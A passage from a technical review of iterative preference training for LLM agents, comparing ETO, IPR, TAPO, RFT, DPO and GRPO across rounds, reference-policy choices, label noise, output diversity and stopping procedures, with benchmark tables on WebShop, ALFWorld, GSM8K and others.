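When expert trajectories are the preferred half of each pair, a new round replaces only the rejected trajectories. Song and colleagues rerun the agent on the same training tasks and compare its attempts with the same expert trajectories. IPR, the step-level method of *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, also keeps using the SFT agent's rollouts to estimate the value of each action. By round four, those values describe how well an action would work out for an agent three rounds out of date. If an action leads to success only for the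 newer, more skilled agent, its estimated value will be too low.

Self-pairing replaces the winners as well, because they come from the agent's latest attempts. The agent therefore learns from better examples as it improves.

The tasks usually stay the same from round to round under either kind of pairing. Xiong and colleagues, however, divided their mathematics agents' 60,000 training problems into three separate sets and used one set per round. Those problems were made from about 15,000 originals, which other researchers had reworded, reversed or combined into new questions, so a problem in round three may be a rewording of one from round one.

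### A thousand tasks over three rounds

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks with a binary reward and a successful expert trajectory for each. The SFT agent solves 60% of them, then 70% after one round of training and 75% after two. With one attempt per task, expert pairing gives 400 pairs for round one, 300 for round two and 250 for round three.

If the agent never fails a task it has already solved, the 250 tasks in round three were also in both earlier rounds, so they supply 750 of the 950 pairs. With ETO's three SFT epochs and three DPO epochs per round, the model trains on the expert trajectory for each of those 250 tasks twelve times. It trains on the expert trajectories for the 600 easiest tasks three times, all during SFT.

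This gives the model many chances to memorise the expert's wording of 250 particular solutions, which lowers the loss without helping on new tasks. The later rounds also don't directly reward the agent for keeping the skills it uses on the other tasks. If an update breaks a training task that the agent used to solve, the task comes back as a pair in the next round, but the developer won't notice similar damage on new tasks without testing for it.

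Checker errors also make up a growing share of the data. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects the agent's valid solution on 20 of the 1,000 tasks. These tasks never leave the training set, because the agent can't pass them by solving them correctly. They make up 5% of the pairs in round one, 6.7% in round two and 8% in round three, although the checker hasn't changed.

With graded rewards, the number of pairs falls more slowly, because an agent can improve and still score below the expert. With either kind of reward, even the first iteration may produce fewer pairs than test scores suggest, because SFT has already trained the agent on expert solutions to these same tasks.

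Self-pairing gets no pairs from a task once the agent solves it every time. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. They still had 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round because they started with many problems and sampled 30 attempts at each. In the first round, the agent solved 92.5% of the problems at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 83% in 12 and 60% in 6. But training with 12 attempts per problem worked nearly as well as training with 30. After three rounds, the agent scored 83.5% on GSM8K with 12 and 83.9% with 30, and 51.2% on MATH with either. With 6, it scored 82.0% and 49.2%.

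### Resetting or fixing the reference policy

ETO makes the latest model the reference policy at the start of each round, while Agentic-DPO keeps the SFT model throughout. The DPO objective shows what this changes. If training reached the exact optimum in every round, resetting the reference would give, after $T$ rounds,

$$\pi_T(e \mid u) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(e \mid u)\; e^{\,T\, r(u,e)/\beta}.$$

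If the reference is updated to the previous policy each round, every round multiplies that policy by the same factor, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same target as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. Suppose the SFT model finds two trajectories equally likely, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the target gives the better one 73% of their combined probability after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. With a fixed reference, the target stays at 73%, and new data only help the model get closer to it.

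Real training stops well short of the optimum, but resetting the reference also affects pairs that recur. In the desk-lamp example, training lowered the weight on the pair's gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the agent makes the same mistake in round two, the weight starts at 0.5 with a reset reference and at 0.27 with a fixed one. In the thousand-task example, resetting therefore pushes the model at full strength towards the same 250 expert trajectories three times.

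Xiong and colleagues found that resetting the reference model between rounds worked better than keeping it fixed. They trained Gemma-1.1-7B for three rounds each way. With a reset reference, the final model scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH, compared with 79.9% and 48.0% with a fixed one. The two methods are identical in round one, after which the model scored 81.5% and 49.1%, so two more rounds with a fixed reference seem to have made it worse.

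They suggest that resetting works here because the reward is accurate. Mathematics problems have known answers, so training further towards higher reward mostly means solving more problems. When the reward is only a rough guide to what people want, as in general chat, the model may move further towards the reward's errors. They also expect that keeping the model closer to the original would better protect skills outside the training tasks, which the GSM8K and MATH scores don't measure.

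Constraining the model too weakly to its reference within a round also lowered final accuracy. With the reference reset each round, the final model scored 81.7% on GSM8K at $\beta = 0.01$, 83.9% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 82.8% at $\beta = 0.5$. The lowest value gave the largest gain in round one but smaller gains in later rounds. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the model's attempts becoming less varied, which left less to learn from in the next round.

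Chen and Yuille don't compare their fixed reference with a reset one, so their results can't settle which is better for agents.

### Results by round

With ETO, the agent improves for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and then gets worse. On ALFWorld, only the first round helps, and the agent scores below its SFT score after rounds two and three.

IPR and the mathematics agent improve for more rounds. The table shows average reward, multiplied by 100, for IPR with Llama-2-7B, and accuracy in percent for Xiong and colleagues' mathematics agent with Gemma-1.1-7B. The mathematics agent ran for three rounds.

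| Round | IPR, WebShop | IPR, InterCodeSQL | IPR, ALFWorld unseen | Mathematics agent, GSM8K | Mathematics agent, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 | | |
| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 | | |

IPR's scores peak in round four on WebShop and InterCodeSQL and in round three on ALFWorld. By round five they are more than 3 points below each peak, though still well above SFT. With at most 200 tasks per test set, a drop this size in one environment could be chance, but it appears in all three, so the decline is probably real.

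IPR also starts slowly. After two rounds, it scores 63.7 on WebShop, compared with ETO's published score of 67.4. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, it scores 68.7 after one round, compared with ETO's 72.4. It overtakes ETO only in round three, when ETO's scores have already begun to fall. IPR's weaker SFT agent explains part of the early deficit on WebShop, but not the one on ALFWorld.

The mathematics agent was still improving when training ended. More than half of its total gain came in round one. The round-two gains of 1.0 and 0.6 points are within the margin of error for test sets of 1,319 and 5,000 problems, but the total gains of 6.4 and 5.1 points far exceed it.

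The useful number of Agentic-DPO rounds depends on model size. Chen and Yuille ran up to five rounds on StableToolBench. Their 9-billion-parameter model reached its best score after one round and then mostly stayed level. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more slowly, without clear overfitting. The 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds and then overfitted.

Chen and Yuille suggest that a larger model's first set of mistakes is already close to the decisions it needs to learn. Their larger model may also have had little left to gain, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% before any preference training and the full method added 1.9 points. The 2-billion-parameter model started at 83.4% and gained 7.5 points.

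### Does the agent run out of variety?

An agent that approaches a task the same way every time produces few new losers and, under self-pairing, few new winners. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If pass@1 rises and pass@k doesn't, the agent has become more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve but hasn't learned to solve new ones.

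Xiong and colleagues found that preference training raised pass@k when $k$ was small, but beyond 16 attempts the trained models did about as well as the SFT model. This limits what further rounds of self-pairing can achieve, although expert pairing can still supply a winning trajectory for a problem the agent never solves.

Other studies differ on how much variety training removes and at what stage. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) samples 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from Gemma-2-2B after progressively longer SFT. The solutions became less varied in final answer, sequence of arithmetic operations and meaning, until the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning. ETO may have the same problem because it trains on the same expert trajectories every round.

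*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two families of models that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. One family lost most of its output variety during SFT, and the other lost most of it during DPO. In the first family, DPO slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks. DPO therefore does not always reduce variety, and its effect depends partly on how much variety remains after SFT.

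*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds no consistent loss in models trained by reinforcement learning. In its comparisons, pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1, and they fell about as often as pass@1 did. These measures allow at most 10 attempts per problem, and the mathematics agents' advantage disappeared at 16, so the two findings are compatible.

None of these three studies repeats the cycle of collecting and training. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) does, using small models that train on text written by the previous iteration's models. Either a single model trained on all the text, or the text was split between 2, 4 or 16 models. The single model did best for only the first two or three iterations, after which its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose quickly. Over ten iterations,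 four models had the lowest average perplexity. These results don't predict when ETO will stall, because its agent gets outside information from the rewards used to filter its attempts and the expert trajectories they are compared with.

### Why the gains stop

Researchers have proposed several causes, but they have tested few of them, and none in the environments where ETO declined.

Song and colleagues suggest that gains stop because the fixed training tasks and expert trajectories limit the number and variety of pairs, so the model eventually overfits. Weimin Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for IPR. Neither group tested its explanation by training on new tasks. The mathematics agent had new problems each round and kept improving, but there was no comparison run that repeated the old ones.

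Some evidence suggests that repetition alone doesn't cause a decline within three rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with DPO, sampling new responses to the training prompts each round. With no errors added to the labels, the model won 58.2%, 62.0% and 63.9% of comparisons with the SFT model after rounds one, two and three. But it trained on 12,000 examples for one epoch per round, so it had much less opportunity to overfit than an ETO agent that goes through fewer than 2,000 tasks three times per round.

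Expert trajectories used as winners don't improve as the agent does, and they may become less useful once it has learned what it can from them. Nobody has compared fixed and fresh winners over several rounds with everything else unchanged. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing fresh winners. In each round, a 30-billion-parameter teacher model wrote new winners and losers for a small legal question-answering model, based on the kinds of error the small model made. Most of the gain still came in the first one or two of four rounds. Fresh winners therefore don't guarantee continued progress, although the small model may have stalled because it was approaching its teacher's accuracy.

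Song and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's binary success-or-failure reward made the decline there worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics agent and IPR on ALFWorld also had binary rewards, and both improved for three rounds. IPR may benefit from averaging five rollouts, which turns the binary reward into a score with six possible values. But IPR also adds an SFT term, so comparing it with ETO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

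**Label noise** is the only proposed cause that researchers have varied directly. Fu and Xue swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs each round. The table shows the resulting model's win rate (%) against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
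| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With 10% or 30% of pairs swapped, the model improved in round two and declined in round three. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, and the model stayed close to the SFT model. The drop from 61.5 to 59.7 is small for a test set of 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the same round.

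So label noise can turn steady gains into a decline. It may not have done so for ETO, since WebShop and ALFWorld score attempts by fixed rules. Noise is more plausible for IPR on WebShop, where five rollouts and a very low threshold determine which action is labeled better. It is also a serious risk when a language model grades the attempts.

Drift from the SFT model isn't harmful in itself, since the mathematics agent did better when the reference policy was updated than when it was kept fixed. ALFWorld's results also fit poorly with drift as the main cause of the decline. Song and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for ALFWorld and 0.1 for the other two environments. The higher value should have restrained the model more, yet performance declined first on ALFWorld.

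The most likely reason ETO's gains stop is overfitting to a few recurring pairs, and each reset of the reference model makes training push on those pairs again. A simple test would be to run ETO for four rounds on the same tasks, then repeat the run with new tasks in each round and the same number of pairs.

### Ways to keep improving

New tasks address the most likely reason that gains stop. Weimin Xiong and colleagues suggest asking GPT-4 to write them. Each new task needs a reliable score and, for expert pairing, a demonstration. Dividing existing tasks between rounds avoids this work but helps only if there are enough of them. ETO's 1,938 WebShop tasks would give 646 per round over three rounds. If the agent solved a third of those outright, about 430 pairs would remain per round.

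Xiong and colleagues found that mixing in attempts from an earlier model improved results. For each problem, they took 20 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. In round one, the 10 came from an SFT checkpoint with less training. The final agent scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH, compared with 83.1% and 49.5% when all 30 attempts came from the current model. Without the mixture, MATH accuracy stopped improving in round three.

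This is different from keeping old pairs, because the older model attempts the new round's problems. Old pairs might still help. In the thousand-task example, adding the first-round pairs to round three would bring back 150 tasks the agent now solves, and might stop it from forgetting them. But the losers in those pairs show mistakes the agent has mostly stopped making, which strengthens the squeezing effect. A small share of old pairs, or an SFT loss on the old winners alone, would be less risky. *DIVE* (2025) notes a similar recommendation, from work on models that train on their own text, to keep a balanced mix of human and model-generated data.

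An SFT term can also reduce variety when the agent generated the winning trajectories itself. When Xiong and colleagues added one, their agent peaked in round two and scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH, about 2 points lower on each than without the term. The term kept the winners more probable, as intended, but it improved scores only when they started from a model with 100 steps of SFT. After one round, that model scored 61.0% on GSM8K with the term and 57.8% without it. A developer whose agent has already had thorough SFT could therefore try lowering the term's weight in later rounds.

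Fu and Xue change the reference policy instead of the data. Their method, TPMM-DPO, averages the parameters of all the models so far:

$$\theta^{*} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t = 1,$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the SFT model and $\theta^{(t)}$ the model after round $t$. The merged model becomes the reference for the next round. To choose the weights $\alpha_t$, the method freezes all the models and adjusts only the weights, so that the merged model gives winners more probability than losers. A bonus for spreading the weights stops the method from picking a single model.

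With 10% of labels swapped, this method raised the round-three win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. A plain average of the models reached 63.7%, and learned weights without the spreading bonus reached 63.0%. The method also raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% with no added noise, so it does more than limit the damage from wrong labels. It helped little when half the labels were wrong.

A merged reference lies between a fixed one and a fully reset one. In chat, merging did better than resetting, and for the mathematics agent, resetting did better than keeping the reference fixed. Nobody has yet tested a merged reference with agents. Its main drawback is that the developer has to store every round's model. The developer also has to compute probabilities under the merged model while learning the weights.

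### When researchers choose the best round

Published results can make repeated training look better than it is. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* reports the best score over all rounds for both IPR and ETO. IPR's main results are its highest scores on each benchmark, which come from round four on WebShop and InterCodeSQL and round three on ALFWorld. The paper lists training and test tasks but no validation set, so the researchers seem to have chosen the rounds by their test scores.

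With a fixed limit of four rounds, IPR would have scored 73.5 instead of 74.7 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. Its lead over ETO would have shrunk from 2.3 points (about three tasks) to 1.1 (one or two tasks). The limit would not have changed the results on the other two benchmarks, but the researchers could not have known in advance that four was the right number.

Choosing the best round favours lucky scores. Suppose several rounds produce equally good agents, and chance moves each test score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). On average, the best of two scores will be 1.1 points too high, the best of three 1.7 and the best of five 2.3. This bias favours IPR and ETO over SFT, which has only one score. It also favours whichever method ran for more rounds.

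Chen and Yuille used five rounds for every model in their main experiments, although their 2-billion-parameter model did best in an earlier round. Xiong and colleagues set aside 1,000 training problems and used them to choose between saved models. Neither approach uses the test set to choose the final model.

### When to stop

A developer can use the following procedure:

1. Before SFT, divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets. Keep near-copies, such as rewordings of the same instruction, in the same set.
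2. Run the SFT agent on the validation tasks. After each round, run the new agent on the same tasks with the same settings, and save the model.
3. Record the average reward and success rate, the number of new pairs, and the share of those pairs that come from tasks in the previous round. For self-pairing, also record pass@8 or a similar measure.
4. Stop after two rounds in a row that fail to beat the best validation score so far. Go back to the best model, even if that is the SFT agent.
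5. Run that model on the test tasks once, and report how many rounds were tried.

Waiting for two poor rounds before stopping takes extra computing time, but it can be worthwhile. In IPR's WebShop results, round two added only 0.1 points and the next two rounds added 7.6, so a developer who stopped after round two would have missed most of the improvement.

The validation set has to be large enough to detect a change in success rate between rounds. Suppose 20% of tasks change from success to failure, or the reverse, between two rounds. With 200 validation tasks, the standard error of the change in success rate is 3.2 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks it is 1.4 points, but few agent datasets are large enough to set aside 1,000 tasks for validation. Running each task several times reduces the error from the agent's random sampling, but not the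 error from having few tasks.

A round can also run too long. Xiong and colleagues tested their model every 50 updates and usually found the best version between updates 150 and 600. With 15,000 to 20,000 pairs in batches of 32, an epoch takes about 470 to 625 updates, so the best version often came before the end of the first epoch. ETO's three epochs may therefore be too many in later rounds, when most pairs come from tasks the model has already trained on.

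## Comparison with filtered fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning

For a developer who can score an agent's attempts, the two main alternatives to ETO are RFT, which ignores the failures, and online reinforcement learning, which collects new attempts throughout training. ETO scored higher than RFT and PPO in every column of Song and colleagues' main table in 2024. RFT beats trajectory DPO in some newer experiments, and GRPO beats ETO in others.

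### What failures add to RFT

RFT has practical advantages over DPO. It needs no preference pairs or reference policy, and it can use successes on tasks the agent always solves. If the checker wrongly rejects a valid attempt, RFT only loses a training example, whereas DPO may train the agent to avoid such attempts.

RFT also gives up less information than one might expect. Let $s(e) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid u)$ be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make trajectory $e$ more likely. The probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one, so these directions cancel when averaged over the agent's own fresh attempts. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, then

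$$p\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{success}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{failure}] = 0,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{success}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{success}]}{1-p}.$$

DPO's first update on self-pairs follows the difference on the left, and RFT's first update follows the numerator on the right. On any one task, the two updates point in the same direction on average. Using failures changes how much weight each task gets and usually reduces the noise from having only a few attempts.

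This holds only for the first update. As the model changes, the stored attempts are no longer samples of its current behaviour, and the two methods diverge. The claim doesn't hold at all for expert pairing, because the winning attempts come from the expert. In that case, the agent's failures show what it tends to do wrong, which the expert's successes don't.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show how strong RFT can be. They trained Qwen3-4B by SFT and then by several other methods, and tested each model with eight attempts per task. The last column is the average over WebShop and the seen and unseen test sets of ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

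| Training after SFT | WebShop | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld unseen | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| DPO | 74.3 | 77.6 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| RFT | 82.1 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| NSR | 78.4 | 80.7 | 89.8 | 85.6 |
| TAPO | 81.9 | 84.5 | 94.6 | 89.4 |

RFT beats DPO on all five test sets, by 1.6 to 7.8 points, whereas DPO beat RFT in the 2024 results. One plausible reason is that Qwen3-4B probably solves more training tasks than Llama-2-7B did, and in more ways, which provides more successful trajectories for RFT to train on.

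Training on failures also helped without the DPO loss. NSR, which weights every success +1 and every failure −1, scored slightly higher than RFT on average, and TAPO scored higher still.

### TAPO: successes and failures without explicit pairs

In TAPO (Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization), Zhou and colleagues' own method, the frozen SFT model makes several attempts at a task. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward of 1 or 0 and receives the same advantage $A_i$ that GRPO would give it. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, but TAPO ignores tokens the model was almost certain about, which it identifies by their low entropy. An entropy threshold of 0.01 removes about half the tokens. In a shopping agent, the bracket that closes a click command would usually fall below the threshold,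 but the choice of product might not.

For each remaining token, let $w$ be its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy. TAPO maximizes

$$\min\big(w A_i,\; \text{clip}(w,\, 0.8,\, 1.1)\, A_i\big),$$

where the clip function holds $w$ between the two limits. A token in a failed attempt gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%, and one in a successful attempt gets none once its probability has risen by 10%. DPO has no such limit for single tokens, which is one reason its losers can become extremely improbable. TAPO also adds an imitation loss on the successful attempts, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for the main loss.

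Zhou and colleagues call TAPO pair-free, but like GRPO and self-pairing it needs both a success and a failure on the same task. A theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* makes the connection exact for GRPO with binary rewards and no clipping. If $m$ of $K$ attempts succeed and $n$ fail, the gradient is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the averages of $s(e)$ over the successes and the failures. This is the same as pairing every success with every failure. DPO's gradient on a pair also points along $s(e_w) - s(e_l)$, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. So what TAPO gains over ordinary self-pairing is the use of every attempt in a mixed group, along with the clipping and the token filter.

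In TAPO's ablations, learning from failures improved on RFT in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld but not in WebShop. Without its main loss, TAPO reduces to RFT. Adding that loss raised the score on unseen ScienceWorld tasks from 79.2 to 84.5 and on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 83.8 to 94.6, while the WebShop score went from 82.1 to 81.9. The token filter accounts for about half of the ALFWorld gain, since the score without it was 88.9.

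The headline scores are somewhat flattering because they combine different lengths of training, three epochs for WebShop and five for ALFWorld. With three epochs, the agent scored 91.6 on unseen ALFWorld, still well above RFT.

### Software and command-line agents

*Agent-RLVR* compares DPO with RFT on harder tasks. The agent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, fixes reported bugs in real Python projects, and a fix counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. The team collected 4,093 pairs from 817 training problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote some of the winning trajectories. They trained the agent by SFT on a fifth of the successful trajectories, then ran one round of DPO. The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues.

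| Training | Issues fixed at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| RFT | 20.8% |
| DPO without guided attempts | 19.8% |
| DPO with guided attempts | 22.4% |

The full method scores 1.6 points higher than RFT, a difference of eight issues out of 500. The paper reports ±3.5 and ±3.6 for the two scores and calls these standard deviations, but they match 95% confidence intervals for that number of tasks. Either way, the difference could easily be chance. Without the guided attempts, in which hints from another model help the agent on problems it failed, DPO was no better than RFT.

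The guided attempts worked better with DPO than with RFT. Adding them to RFT lowered its score from 20.8% to 16.8%, which the team attributes to overfitting to the guidance prompt. With DPO, they also raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would succeed, from 34.2% to 38.4%. DPO's advantage here may therefore come from using successful attempts that lowered RFT's score when it imitated them.

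The team expects online reinforcement learning to do better and cites one agent that might support this. SWE-RL, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with GRPO, scored 41.0%. But it used 11 million training examples and a more elaborate procedure for producing fixes, so the gap of almost 19 points can't be attributed to the algorithm.

Peng and colleagues tested one round of DMPO on their LiteCoder-Terminal agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt.

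| Benchmark | After SFT | After DMPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 14.69 | 14.38 | −0.31 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.78 | 6.10 | +1.32 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 21.50 | 23.00 | +1.50 |

The first two rows each average four runs. The SFT agent's score had a standard deviation across runs of 1.20 points on version 1.0 and 1.83 on version 2.0. If the DMPO agent's score varies as much, the difference between the two agents' averages on version 2.0 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, the same size as the gain. On version 1.0, the loss is one success in 320 attempts.

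Peng and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs on Pro, where the gain is three tasks out of 200, or 1.5 points. If scores there vary about as much as on the other two benchmarks, two single runs of the same agent would often differ by 1 or 2 points, so the agent may have improved slightly or not at all. They also had no RFT agent for comparison, so even a real gain wouldn't show that training on failures had helped.

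The settings may have limited DMPO's performance. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the first five turns of a long trajectory get 83% of the total weight, and the tenth turn gets 4% of the first turn's weight. Expert trajectories in this project average 27 turns, so if the agent's attempts were similarly long, training had almost no influence on the second half of the task.

Training on failures helps most clearly when an agent has a specific bad habit. In *DeLoop*, DPO reduced looping far more than imitation did. This barely improved the 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate, but Chen and colleagues report gains of 7.2 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

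### How fresh the attempts must be

If DPO and GRPO push along the same pairwise directions, much of the difference between ETO and online reinforcement learning should come from the age of the data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied that age directly. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated responses while another trained on them, and every $s$ updates the training code replaced the generating copy with the latest model. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, offline if the copy is never replaced, and semi-online in between.

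The table shows percent accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat judged by GPT-4o. The chat models were trained separately from the mathematics models, using a reward model instead of an answer checker.

| Training | Writing copy replaced | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
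| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO gained a little over half as much as the online methods on Math500, and about a quarter as much in chat. In mathematics, however, the copy of the model that generates attempts could be replaced every 100 updates, and this worked as well as replacing it after every update. Online DPO also performed as well as GRPO in mathematics.

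ETO's rounds on WebShop have at most about 180 updates each, so by this measure ETO is closer to semi-online training than to offline training. But ETO stops after two rounds, whereas the semi-online runs replaced the copy many times. ETO also passes over the same pairs three times in each round, while the mathematics runs drew on a pool of more than 250,000 problems. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, which 32 updates covered, so $s = 100$ meant going through the prompts about three times between replacements, much like an ETO round. Lanchantin and colleagues found that setting too unstable to use. Repetition may therefore matter more than the number of updates, although the chat runs also had a different kind of reward.

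Some of their other findings bear on choices that an ETO user has to make:

- In mathematics, keeping the reference policy fixed made responses suddenly much shorter and lowered the validation reward. This agrees with the mathematics agents described earlier, which did better when the reference was reset.
- An SFT term brought no benefit. The winners' probability hadn't fallen much in the first place.
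- Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one worked about as well as choosing one pair at random.

These experiments used single responses, and stale data could hurt an agent more. But agent attempts take longer to collect, so semi-online training saves more time. While the copy of the model that generates attempts stays fixed, many machines can run attempts in parallel without waiting for the next update.

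*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* reports a result for agents that seems to contradict the close match between DPO and GRPO. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with search and coding tools, and each preference pair consists of the best and worst of four attempts by the current model. Bamboogle and 2Wiki contain questions that require several searches, GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, and AIME24 is a mathematics competition. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for agents with several modules.

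| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Trajectory DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| Trajectory DPO and pairs of matching steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| The same, with extra weight on hard pairs | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Trajectory DPO trails Flow-GRPO by 8 to 16 points, even though it trains on fresh attempts. The theorem about gradients doesn't cover how far each update goes or how many attempts it uses, and DPO here used only two of the four. Its pairs also differ from GRPO's in content because the score that ranks the attempts includes small penalties for tool calls and extra turns. A pair can therefore consist of two correct answers, one of which took longer.

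The paper also concludes from the theorem that DPO avoids repeated sampling from the current policy. That doesn't follow, because the theorem assumes that the attempts come from the current policy. The same formula can be applied to old attempts, but the result is no longer GRPO's gradient.

### Online reinforcement learning on ALFWorld and AppWorld

PPO scored 22.1 on ALFWorld, which Song and colleagues attributed to the instability of reinforcement learning. Later results don't support such a general conclusion. PPO did much better with IPR's step values, so the sparse reward was at least part of the problem, and Du and colleagues' online agent completes 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks.

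PPO's value model may be another part of the explanation. When an attempt lasts ten turns and ends in a single reward of 0 or 1, the value model's predictions can be poor for a long time, and updates based on them can damage skills the agent already has. Many newer methods, including GRPO, don't use a value model. They also start from better base models, so the improvement since 2024 isn't all due to the algorithms.

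A high score on ALFWorld does not require continuous updating. TAPO takes its attempts from a frozen reference policy, and it scored 95.6 on seen tasks with a smaller model than Du and colleagues used.

LOOP, which Kevin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an online method for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. As *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, LOOP makes $K$ attempts at a task and compares each with the average of the others:

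$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The reward $R_i$ is the share of the task's tests that attempt $i$ passes. If four attempts earn 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, their advantages are −0.53, 0, 0 and +0.53. With a binary reward, the first three would all count equally as failures.

LOOP then applies PPO's clipped loss, which lets it use each batch of attempts for several updates. With only one update per batch, it becomes an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* made one update per batch because of limited computing power, but associates LOOP's stronger variants with reusing batches. So a successful online method can also train on data from a slightly older policy, provided something limits how far the policy moves.

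LOOP leaves out the hardest group of AppWorld tasks because training on them hurt performance. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) attributes this to starvation, meaning that an agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no useful comparisons. The case for ETO over online reinforcement learning is strongest on these tasks because expert pairing produces the most pairs there, though the developer needs a demonstration for each task.

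Online methods sometimes discard failures too. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a web-search agent with RLOO and discards attempts that failed because of timeouts or server errors, so that faults in the environment don't penalize the agent. It also discards attempts that run too long or use up all their turns. Discarding these keeps training stable, but the agent gets no direct penalty for failing to finish, so this filter suits an agent that seldom gets stuck.

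### ETO and GRPO on the same models

Chen and Yuille compared ETO, GRPO and their own Agentic-DPO on StableToolBench and tau-bench retail, using three sizes of Qwen3.5, the same expert trajectories and three random seeds. StableToolBench tests whether the agent calls the right tools. In tau-bench retail, the agent handles a shop's customer requests over many turns, with a language model playing the customer. The scores are percentages.

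| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | 4B | 9B | tau-bench retail, 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 65.2 | 78.5 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| SFT with varied formats | 83.4 | 82.0 | 92.2 | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 85.2 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
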